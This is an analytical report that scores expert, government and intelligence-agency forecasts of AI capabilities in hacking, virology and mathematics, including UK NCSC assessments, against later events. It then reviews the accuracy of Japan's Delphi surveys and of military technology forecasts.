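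The respondents' worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, which was the most important of the five benchmarks for a security official. They expected the best model to score 62 percent, but it scored 82 percent. Some respondents had assumed that companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most gave a date after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. *AIs are expert level at many virology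 skills* gives o3's accuracy as 43.8 percent, compared with an average of 22.1 percent for virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

The forecast dates were therefore more than five years too late, and anyone who had checked the newest model would have made a more accurate forecast. The experts knew virology but were apparently unaware of what recent models could do in it. If someone can test a capability that week, a panel should never have to guess about it.

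Forecasters instead overestimated how well novices with AI would do in Active Site's trial. Parry and colleagues found that the median forecaster expected 27 percent of them to complete the three core tasks, five times the actual share.

| Forecasters | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts came between the other two groups. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

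Experts thought it would take longer than it did for a model to answer virology questions well, and they overestimated how much good answers would help a novice in the lab. Moving every forecast earlier to correct the first error would have made the second one worse.

### Forecasts of harm

The median expert in the 2025 study put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. Since o3 had already done so, the experts' answers implied a risk about five times their starting estimate.

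No realistic track record could show which of those figures is right. A century without such an epidemic has a 74 percent chance if the yearly risk is 0.3 percent, and still a 22 percent chance if it is 1.5 percent. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament does not help settle the matter, because it had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks.

Conditional forecasts are even harder to score. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts expect losses from cybercrime by 2031 to be about 52 percent higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. Only one of those futures will happen, so nobody can observe the difference.

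Forecasts of AI adoption have a short and mixed record. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate of uplift, but the rating is weaker evidence than a trial because it is OpenAI's judgement of its own models.

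### The mathematics forecasts of 2025

Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys more than 330 experts and about 60 superforecasters every month. Between August and September 2025 it asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. One respondent wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this kind of creative work "at all".

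About a year later, AI had solved two. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026, but that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's Claude.

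Even so, the 2027 forecasts will probably score very well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute recognises the solution, at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2 percent for 2027 and 40 percent for 2030. The Clay institute cannot recognise the 2026 proofs before late 2028, so the experts' 10 percent for 2027 will have a Brier score of 0.01 and Mayland's 2 percent a score of 0.0004. Both are close to the perfect score of 0, even though AI solved two of the problems in that period. If the Clay institute recognises a proof by 2030, the median expert's 20 percent for that date will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40 percent will score 0.36.

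A round of feedback might have helped. Mayland had given weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems, and had expected other panelists to take more account of it. Mayland thought the Clay institute's rules might explain their lower forecasts, but also noted that panelists did not all have the same information.

In a more recent survey, AI progress nearly reached the experts' year-end forecast before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task the best model would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. On this measure, METR's time horizon, the best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast as 3.4 hours.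 On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, so more than four fifths of the increase the experts expected by the end of the year had already happened.

### How wording changes the answer

Forecast dates for human-level AI get the most attention, and they depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50 percent chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap cannot reflect a real difference between the two events. Researchers also gave earlier forecasts when asked in which year the chance would reach 50 percent than when asked for the chance by a particular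 year.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest, but newer questions have similar problems. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together, those forecasts imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The question is also about what panelists will agree on, which is not quite the same as what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise the report that launched the panel after readers objected to its description of another such question, according to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

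### Specialists or generalists

Neither specialists nor superforecasters have consistently made better forecasts. Specialists were less wrong about AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, and superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial. A likely reason is that superforecasters start from how often things have happened before. This works well for a trial, since most new aids help less than their supporters hope, but badly for a technology that is improving faster than anything in the historical record.

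Superforecasters may also have adjusted their expectations. In the spring 2026 survey, they expected models to handle eight-hour software tasks at 80 percent reliability by 2028, two years before the experts' median date. An official who still discounts superforecasters for underestimating AI progress would be relying on evidence from 2022.

As some defenders of forecasting panels point out, a few famous misses are not enough to judge a panel by, because events that a well-calibrated panel considers unlikely will sometimes happen. But good overall calibration can hide a consistent error on one subject. Suppose a panel gives a 5 percent chance to each of 100 events, and five of them happen. Its calibration is perfect. But if 20 of the events were advances in AI, and all five that happened were among them, the panel gave a 5 percent chance to AI advances that happened 25 percent of the time.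 A government that relied on the panel for warnings about AI would have missed all five. Panels should therefore report their record on AI capabilities separately, and do the same for dangerous capabilities once enough questions have been settled.

### Who chooses the questions

Governments have paid for some of this work but run little of it. The OECD produced the capability indicators, and the European Union helped pay for the technical report behind them (OECD, 2025). IARPA sponsored the tournament that identified the first superforecasters. Researchers outside government ran the 2022 tournament, the biology studies, LEAP, the 2025 survey and the survey of AI researchers. Officials can read the published results but did not choose the questions.

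Those questions often don't cover what a government needs to know. The National Cyber Security Centre, for example, can't learn from a forecast of Cybench scores when a model will get through a defended network. AISI could have asked its own staff and outside forecasters for the probability that a model would solve Zero Energy by each quarter of 2026 and 2027. It had plenty of time to do this while building the range, and the answers would have shown exactly how surprised it was.

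## Official predictions about AI, checked against events

AISI published no odds on Zero Energy in advance, but another British agency had made a public forecast about automated hacking. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, released in May 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that fully automated, advanced cyberattacks were unlikely in the period to 2027. Such forecasts are easier to check in Britain than in most countries because British intelligence assessors use words such as "unlikely" for fixed ranges of probability.

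### What "unlikely" means

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the scale. The last two columns below give the Brier score each term would receive, calculated from the midpoint of its range.

| Official term | Probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
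| Unlikely | 25–35% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 0.00 | 0.95 |

If assessors call an event "unlikely", meaning a probability of about 0.3, and it happens, they score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, which is poor. But one such score doesn't show bad judgement, because about three in ten "unlikely" events should happen. A forecast of "realistic possibility" scores much the same whether or not the event happens, so it can hardly be wrong and tells the reader little.

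Assessors use words rather than percentages because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise. The scale works only if assessors use its terms as defined, but Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts use a wide variety of phrases for uncertainty and may not use the standard ones as intended.

The scale expresses only how likely an event is, so assessors must define the event and give a date separately. British assessors can also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending partly on how fast the subject is changing. The NCSC's two published assessments of AI and cyberattacks, from 2024 and 2025, include no such rating, although a low one would be an obvious option because AI is changing quickly.

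### Twelve claims and their verdicts

The table below scores twelve claims from six documents. Two are UK government papers for the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* and *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the second of which was written by the Government Office for Science. Two are NCSC assessments, the one from May 2025 and *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024. The fifth is *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body. The sixth is *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint statement from June 2026 by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

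"Early" means that the prediction put an event too soon, and "late" means that the event came sooner than the prediction allowed.

| Source | Claim | Probability | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, October 2023 | Generative AI "is unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" | 25–35% | 2025 | Right |
| UK government, October 2023 | Open models "highly unlikely to be more capable than leading commercial frontier models by 2025" | 10–20% | 2025 | Right |
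| UK government, October 2023 | Risks to politics and society "becoming as significant as digital risks" | None given | 2025 | Wrong (false alarm) |
| UK government, October 2023 | A few more companies "likely to enter the market in the next 18 months" | 55–75% | April 2025 | Right |
| UK government, October 2023 | Demand for high-quality text "estimated to outstrip supply by 2026" | None given | 2026 | Early |
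| NCSC, January 2024 | "More advanced uses are unlikely to be realised before 2025" | 25–35% | 2025 | Right |
| NCSC, January 2024 | "Minimal uplift" for top state hackers in moving through a network | None given | January 2026 | Late |
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI "will almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks" | 95–100% | January 2026 | Too vague |
| National Academies, March 2025 | No available AI tool "currently possesses the capability to design a virus de novo" | None given | Describes the present | Wrong as worded |
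| NCSC, May 2025 | Development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027" | 25–35% | 2027 | Late on capability, open on use |
| NCSC, May 2025 | AI will improve existing methods of attack "rather than creating novel threat vectors" | 80–90% | 2027 | Right so far |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June 2026 | AI will transform cyberattack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months" | None given | None given | Too vague |

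An error rate calculated from this table would be misleading because the claims are not a random sample. They are public and dated, most are old enough to check, and a few are here because later events made them look wrong. Most are British because Britain publishes assessments in a fixed vocabulary. American security agencies appear only as co-signatories.

Only five of the twelve predictions have both an official probability and an outcome that anyone can score now, and four of those five were right. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the hit rate would run from about 28 to 99 percent. Their average Brier score depends mostly on how one reads a single sentence, the May 2025 claim about automated attacks. The score is 0.16 if that claim counts as a failure and 0.08 if it doesn't.

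### Automated attacks

The October 2023 claim about automated hacking holds whether "by 2025" means the start or the end of that year, though only narrowly for the end. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. People still chose the targets and approved the important steps.

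That campaign is also the best evidence against the NCSC's prediction that AI would give states "minimal uplift" in moving from one computer to the next inside a network. Claude did much of this work with little direction. But this is one company's account of one campaign, in which only a few of the break-ins succeeded, so it is clearer that a state's hackers handed this work to AI than how much they gained by it.

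The NCSC assumed in its 2024 assessment that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which its glossary defines by its impact on society. Ordinary improvements from one model to the next were enough without such a breakthrough.

The May 2025 claim failed sooner. Within a year Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* noted that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Zero Energy fell that autumn, and the agency responded with a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

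Some evidence supports the NCSC's prediction. In most of the summer's incidents, the models got in by methods few people would call advanced, such as reusing exposed passwords. Zero Energy had no human defenders. No one has publicly documented a state or criminal group running an advanced attack from start to finish without people. If the NCSC was predicting what attackers would do, its prediction may still come true.

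But the assessment refers to the "development" of such attacks, and its next sentence is "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." This is most naturally a claim about what the technology can do, and on that reading it was wrong. It is also more certain than the sentence before it. If full automation has a 25 to 35 percent chance, the chance that skilled people remain necessary is only 65 to 75 percent, which is "likely" on the official scale.

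These forecasts are more worrying together than individually, because an agency that keeps rating an event "unlikely" until it happens will be right nearly every time and still give no warning. In October 2023, January 2024 and May 2025, British assessors rated advanced or automated AI hacking "unlikely" over the next one or two years or so. One of the three forecasts was wrong, which is almost exactly the failure rate the scale implies. But the models of May 2025 were far more capable than those of October 2023, and the May 2025 forecast covered a longer period than the 11 months covered by the January 2024 one, so the probability should probably have gone up.

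### Counting attacks

The NCSC's claim that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks seems the easiest to check. In the same assessment, the NCSC proposed treating increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers had learned to use AI effectively. Its annual reviews give the numbers, and The IT Nerd (2026) reported the latest ones in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*.

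| Year to the end of August | Incidents that needed NCSC help | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 |

The agency's test relies on serious incidents, which rise and fall for many reasons besides AI, including the activity of a few criminal gangs. The NCSC may also have changed how it classifies them. Taken at face value, the test implies that attackers made great progress with AI in 2025 and lost it in 2026, which is not believable because the models became much better at hacking over the same period. Nobody has estimated how many attacks there would have been without AI, which is necessary to score the claim.

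The NCSC (2024) annual review had already stated that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, as the NCSC had forecast. That may well be true, but the NCSC was assessing its own forecast.

The agency did better when it predicted how attackers would use AI. In May 2025 it expected AI to improve existing methods, and it expected skilled criminals to adapt commercial tools for penetration testing, in which companies pay people to look for weaknesses in their systems. Eighteen months later it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software designed for penetration testing, often with cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission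 in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

These reports also show how much the verdict on a prediction can depend on when it is checked. The Five Eyes agencies gave their warning of "months" in June. In September, software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen one in early November. Someone who checked the warning then might have called it a false alarm, but three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise. Because the warning set no upper limit on "months" and no threshold for "transform", the agencies could have claimed to be right whether or not attacks had risen.

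### Alarms that came to little

The October 2023 paper on generative AI predicted that by 2025, risks to political systems and societies would become as significant as digital risks such as hacking and fraud. Digital harms did occur. In early 2024, for example, an employee of the engineering company Arup paid about $25 million to fraudsters who had faked colleagues on a video call. More than 60 countries held national elections that year, and Meta reported that in the major ones, AI-made content accounted for less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, but independent researchers also found no good evidence that AI had changed the result of an election.

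The main counterexample is Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 and mentioned undisclosed use of AI among its reasons, although the published evidence was mostly about coordinated TikTok accounts. One disputed case does not make political harm as great as harm from fraud. The table's verdict of "wrong" is still less certain than it looks, because the paper gave no way to compare the two harms, and slow damage to public trust would not show up in election results.

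The same paper contains a warning that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026. Nobody can score this warning, because "could" and "a large proportion" both fit any outcome.

The Government Office for Science passed on an estimate that demand for high-quality text to train models would exceed supply by 2026, which might hold back more capable models. Epoch AI, whose researchers had made the estimate, revised the date in 2024 to between 2026 and 2032. Progress has sped up anyway, partly because reinforcement learning needs less new text. The Office had sensibly hedged by mentioning that developers were exploring synthetic data and had not yet used vast amounts of data other than text.

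Its forecast of new competitors came true when Amazon released its Nova models in December 2024 and Elon Musk's xAI caught up with the leading companies. It had named Amazon and Apple as possibilities, but Apple never built a frontier model. It did not name the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised governments in January 2025, three months before the forecast's deadline. The paper noted that methods needing much less computing power could let other companies compete, which is roughly what happened, but it gave no probability for this.

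The Office also described five scenarios for 2030, with the caution that "Scenarios are not predictions." They cannot be scored, and they don't cover the full range of possible futures because the Office deliberately left out any largely favourable one. Events can still rule a scenario out, and they have already ruled out "AI disappoints", in which AI systems in 2030 still struggle with tasks that have many steps.

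### Viruses designed by AI

The National Academies' claim is a measurement of existing tools rather than a forecast. The Academies are private non-profit institutions, but the US Defense Department sponsored the study, according to the National Academies' *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. The committee concluded that AI could design simple molecules such as toxins but could not design a virus from scratch. The National Academies said that building a replicating virus from designed proteins was "far beyond the capabilities of existing tools". A model would also need data linking viral sequences to traits such as how easily a virus spreads, and very little such data exists.

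In September 2025, six months after the report came out, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that they had used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes this as crossing an important line in biological engineering.

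The Evo models they adapted were already public when the Academies published their report, so the committee was probably wrong about what an available tool could do once experts had tuned it and filtered its output. The same elicitation problem leads AISI to underestimate models in its tests.

The committee can fairly reply that it was concerned with viruses that could cause an epidemic in people. The experiment's template was a bacteriophage with one of the smallest genomes known, and having a template at all makes "from scratch" debatable. Evo's training data also excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants. The experiment does not show that AI can design a dangerous human virus. But it does weaken one of the committee's reasons, because Evo learned to write a working viral genome from sequences alone, without data on traits. The experiment did not test whether sequences alone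 would be enough to design a trait such as transmissibility.

The committee's best idea was a recommended list of triggers, which don't require predicting when AI will gain a capability. Under one of them, officials should assess the risk of bioweapons if AI models can predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. But "predictably" is vague, so it is unclear whether 16 successes in about 300 attempts should count.

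### What the errors have in common

The clearest shared fault is that officials extrapolated from the models available at the time. The October 2023 paper called AI experiments in finding vulnerabilities "significantly less mature at this stage", then gave its judgement about 2025. The description was accurate for 2023 and the judgement held, but the same habit failed in the later assessments. This habit leads to underestimates, and all three misses in the table underestimated what AI could do. The two alarms that came to little were about AI's effect on politics and the supply of data, rather than its capabilities. Forecasting panels have made both kinds of mistake too.

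The errors were harder to see because forecasts confused what AI could do with how people would use it. The NCSC's forecast of automated attacks would have been much better as two separate forecasts, one on whether a model could carry out such an attack in a test and one on whether a real attacker would use a model that way. The first would have been proved wrong in 2026, and the second would still be unresolved. Because the NCSC combined them, its critics and defenders can each cite the reading that supports their view.

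Slow publication probably mattered less. The minister Pat McFadden said the government was declassifying the May 2025 assessment on the day it came out, Tech Monitor reported, so it had been finished some time before. If the gap was six months, models could handle hacking tasks about 2.4 times as long by the time of publication, at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. But the forecast ran to 2027, so six more months of evidence would have helped only if the assessment had also projected the trend forward. The delay was worse for the 2030 scenarios. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) promised the full version "shortly" in October 2023, and the UK government (2023) added it to the summit paper's web page in April 2025. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* includes a warning that it was produced quickly for the summit, which had taken place 17 months before the report was added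 to the page.

Hedged wording makes it harder to hold forecasters responsible for their errors, though it doesn't cause those errors. The NCSC's 2025 assessment says "Technical surprise is likely", which means a 55 to 75 percent chance on the official scale. The October 2023 paper called it almost certain that threats nobody had anticipated would emerge. Both statements are reasonable, but no outcome could show that either was wrong.

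The wording of official predictions also makes false alarms harder to catch than misses. Officials tend to reassure people with specific claims, such as "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", which a single event can prove wrong. Their warnings tend to say that a risk will grow or could become significant, which no event can disprove. This may be part of the reason the table has only two alarms that came to little.

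Public announcements can also drop an assessment's careful wording. The 2024 assessment said that better access for less skilled hackers would "likely contribute" to the ransomware threat. The headline of the NCSC's press release said the threat was "expected to rise with AI", but "expected" is not a term on the scale.

### A forecast for 2028

The agency has since made a new forecast that readers can later check against events. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) covers the period to 2028. In its annual review, the agency called it "highly likely", meaning an 80 to 90 percent chance, that AI-powered malware will feature by then in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. The IT Nerd reported this in its headline as "likely", which would mean 55 to 75 percent.

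The agency will score about 0.02 if the attack happens and about 0.72 if it doesn't, but someone must first define AI-powered malware. If the term covers any malicious program that someone wrote with AI's help, it was already on sale by August 2025, when Anthropic reported that a seller with little technical skill had used Claude to develop ransomware and was offering it to other criminals. If it covers only programs that consult an AI model while they run, the forecast is much bolder. The NCSC could publish a definition now and specify whether "by 2028" means by the first day of that year or the last.

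## How earlier government technology forecasts turned out

Few official forecasts about AI are old enough to score. Governments have been forecasting other technologies for much longer, and reviewers have checked thousands of those predictions. The success rates they report range from 10 percent to more than 80 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they scored the forecasts.

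### Japan's surveys after 20 years

Japan has the longest record. Since 1971 its government has published a Delphi survey about every five years, in which experts predict when particular scientific and technical developments will arrive over the next 30 years. The first survey covered 644 developments and the fifth covered 1,149. About 20 years after each survey, panels of experts judge whether each development has happened fully, partly or not at all. The results below come from *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, a study by the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), a Japanese research foundation.

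| Survey | Year of review | Fully true | Partly true | Not true | Fully or partly true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

On average across the five surveys, 19 percent of the predictions had come fully true after 20 years, and 53 percent had come partly true. The usual summary, that about 70 percent came true, counts partial successes the same as full ones.

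The share of forecasts that came fully true fell with every survey, but the topics also got harder, so the decline doesn't show that the experts got worse. Developments that the experts expected fairly soon made up 24 percent of the first survey and 32 percent of the second, but less than 2 percent of the fifth. Later surveys also had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which depends on society as much as on engineering, and the panels often judged these "partly true".

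Some predictions came true later than forecast. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that the share of predictions that fully came true rises over time, but about 30 percent remain unfulfilled however late they are assessed. Predictions about transport and energy did badly. Those about health, life science, safety and the environment did well if partial successes count, and those about information technology had a high rate of full successes.

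The panels blamed most of the failures on technical difficulty, and in energy, transport and construction they often blamed cost as well. In communications, a different technology had often replaced the one in the forecast. Experts in the 1992 survey expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to reach nearly every country by 2004, but the internet provided the service instead. They had correctly predicted that people would want the service, even though they chose the wrong technology. For a security official, predicting what people will want to do matters more than predicting the technology, since an attacker can use whichever method works.

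The most recent official review is 黒木 and 横尾's *科学技術の中長期展望に対する評価* (2023), from NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys. 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) summarises an assessment that NISTEP had also commissioned, covering 1,596 topics, mostly from the 1997 and 2001 surveys. The assessment again found that about 70 percent had come fully or partly true, without separating the two. The topics included 147 from 1992 that earlier reviewers had already marked as failures. Without those, the rate would be between 67 and 77 percent, depending on how many of them had since come true.

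### What the panels accepted as success

The panels had a lot of freedom. "Partly true" covered predictions that had come true from some points of view but not from others. The panels settled each verdict by discussion, according to *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (横尾, 2010), the Japanese original of Yokoo's article.

Some of the verdicts are hard to defend. In 2009 the panels decided that a 1992 prediction of AI that imitates the brain's thought processes had partly come true, eight years ahead of schedule. They said the same of tourist trips around the Earth by spaceship, which a few very rich people had taken by then. They also gave partial credit to a prediction that human efforts would help balance the Earth's heat budget.

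Assessments of the same survey also changed. The panels of 1994 found that 84 percent of the 1977 predictions had come fully or partly true, but *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016) gives 68 percent. Its figures include the 1987 survey, so they probably come from a review in 2004 or later. Technologies rarely disappear once they exist, so the true rate should have risen by then. The 16-point fall is most likely due to stricter judges, which would mean the success rate depends heavily on who sits on the panel.

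The later assessment was more careful. Its reviewers first looked for press releases and news reports, then sent a questionnaire to a network of specialists about topics this evidence could not settle. But they still counted a prediction as a partial success if its wording was unclear and something similar had happened.

Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because it is often difficult to say in which year a development arrived. The 2009 review therefore counted a technology that experts expected in 1995 as a success even if it reached the market in 2008, and counted one that they correctly expected in 2015 as a failure because it had not arrived yet.

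HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* reports a far lower figure for transport forecasts from the same surveys. The university's researchers examined 647 observations on 167 topics and found that about 25 percent were accurate. Transport was already among the weakest fields in the official reviews, so the general figure of 70 percent shouldn't drop by nearly as much.

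The transport study also raises doubts about the value of a Delphi survey's second round, in which the experts have seen each other's answers. Accuracy was 26.4 percent in the first round and 23.4 percent in the second. That small difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the feedback helped, and it sometimes pushed the experts' estimates further apart. The forecasts were worst for technologies just entering practical use. Alexey Sukharev, one of the researchers, suggests that experts at that stage can't tell which of several rival designs will win, as with battery and hydrogen cars.

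Cuhls objects to counting successes at all, because Japan's surveys are meant to influence the future as well as describe it. In 1972, ministries used the results to steer companies towards the fax machine. If the companies then build it, the forecast has helped to make itself true. If officials drop a technology after reading a survey, the prediction fails even though the survey served its purpose. This is a good reason not to judge the whole programme by its success rate. The objection is weaker for forecasts of threats, because a ministry can't direct what foreign hackers build, though a warning may still prompt defences that stop the predicted attack.

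### Too early, too late and too small

Britain ran a national foresight programme in the mid-1990s that included a large Delphi survey of experts. In *The UK technology foresight programme*, Felix Brandes (2009) compared the experts' estimates with later events and found that developments tended to arrive later than expected, if at all.

Japan's surveys contain a long-running example of the same error. In 1977 the experts expected that by 1993 there would be a way to stop cancer from spreading. In the next three surveys the date moved to 1999, 2002 and 2007 (taking the earlier date where a survey gave two). In each of these four surveys, the date was 15 to 17 years away. In the ninth survey, which NISTEP carried out in 2009, the date was 2023.

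But the same surveys contain large errors in the other direction. The sixth survey asked when scientists would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells, and the experts answered 2015. Shortly after they replied, in February 1997, researchers in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, born the previous July. The experts surveyed in 1971 had come much closer, forecasting 2000. Yokoo's explanation for the later error is that a Delphi survey reports the median answer, so the few people who see a breakthrough coming have little effect on the result.

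Life science developments often arrived earlier than expected. In the 1992 survey, the experts expected 46 of them after 2010, but the panels judged that 29 had come at least partly true by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two developments arrived early. Across all fields and surveys, 20 to 30 percent of the developments that were not yet due at the 20-year review had already come at least partly true.

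The broadest evidence on timing comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), which found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This doesn't necessarily contradict Brandes. Experts in one programme can share a bias that disappears when researchers pool forecasts from many sources. The method of checking could also produce a difference, because a reviewer who looks only at forecasts that have come due will find every event that arrived later than forecast but miss most of those that arrived earlier. Either way, no general correction, such as adding five years, would have improved technology forecasts as a whole.

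Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate, as were those that used quantitative methods such as extending a trend. Forecasts from experts had the highest share of events that eventually happened. The researchers conclude that experts are best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods for predicting when.

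Fye and colleagues found that government forecasts were about as successful as others, but they had to do more interpreting to score the government ones. This makes the finding a little doubtful, because a reviewer deciding what a vague forecast meant already knows what happened. British assessments of AI also need interpreting before anyone can score them.

Forecasts can also be right about a technology but badly wrong about the size of its market. In 1991, Japan's Economic Planning Agency predicted that the country's market for personal mobile communication could reach about $2 billion in 2000 and $5 billion in 2010. The market was about $10 billion in 1999 and had passed $20 billion by 2005, according to Washida and Yahata's *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* (2020). They think the forecasting failure contributed to Japanese companies' loss of the phone market.

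A Delphi review would probably have scored this forecast as a success. Washida and Yahata point out that such reviews judge a forecast by whether anybody has put the technology on the market, regardless of how many people use it. That may be enough for a research ministry, but a ministry worried about jobs mainly needs to know the number of users.

### Military technology for 2020

Forecasts of military technology seem to have been more accurate. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed predictions that various authors made in the 1990s about technologies in 2020, from missiles and guns to unmanned systems. Experts rated the predictions' average accuracy at 0.76.

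That figure is an average score, not the percentage of forecasts that were right. An average of 0.76 could mean that about three quarters of the forecasts were exactly right and the rest worthless, or that every forecast was about three quarters right. The difference matters to someone who has to act on a single forecast. Kott and Perconti also report that 89 percent of the forecasts named a line of research that had produced results or still looked promising. But the forecasts were that armies would have these weapons, so a weapon that still only looks promising after 20 years is not much of a success.

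The assessment came out two years before the target date and used only public information. Secret weapons could therefore have made some forecasts look less accurate than they were, although the assessors did not think this affected their work much.

Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as those of guns and missiles. Fye and colleagues found something similar for computers and robots, but couldn't explain it from their data. Japan's forecasts also had a high rate of full successes for information technology. Together, these results make it fairly likely that the pattern is real. But information technology forecasts were only more accurate than forecasts for other technologies, and could still be wrong, as with the mobile phone.

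### Intelligence estimates

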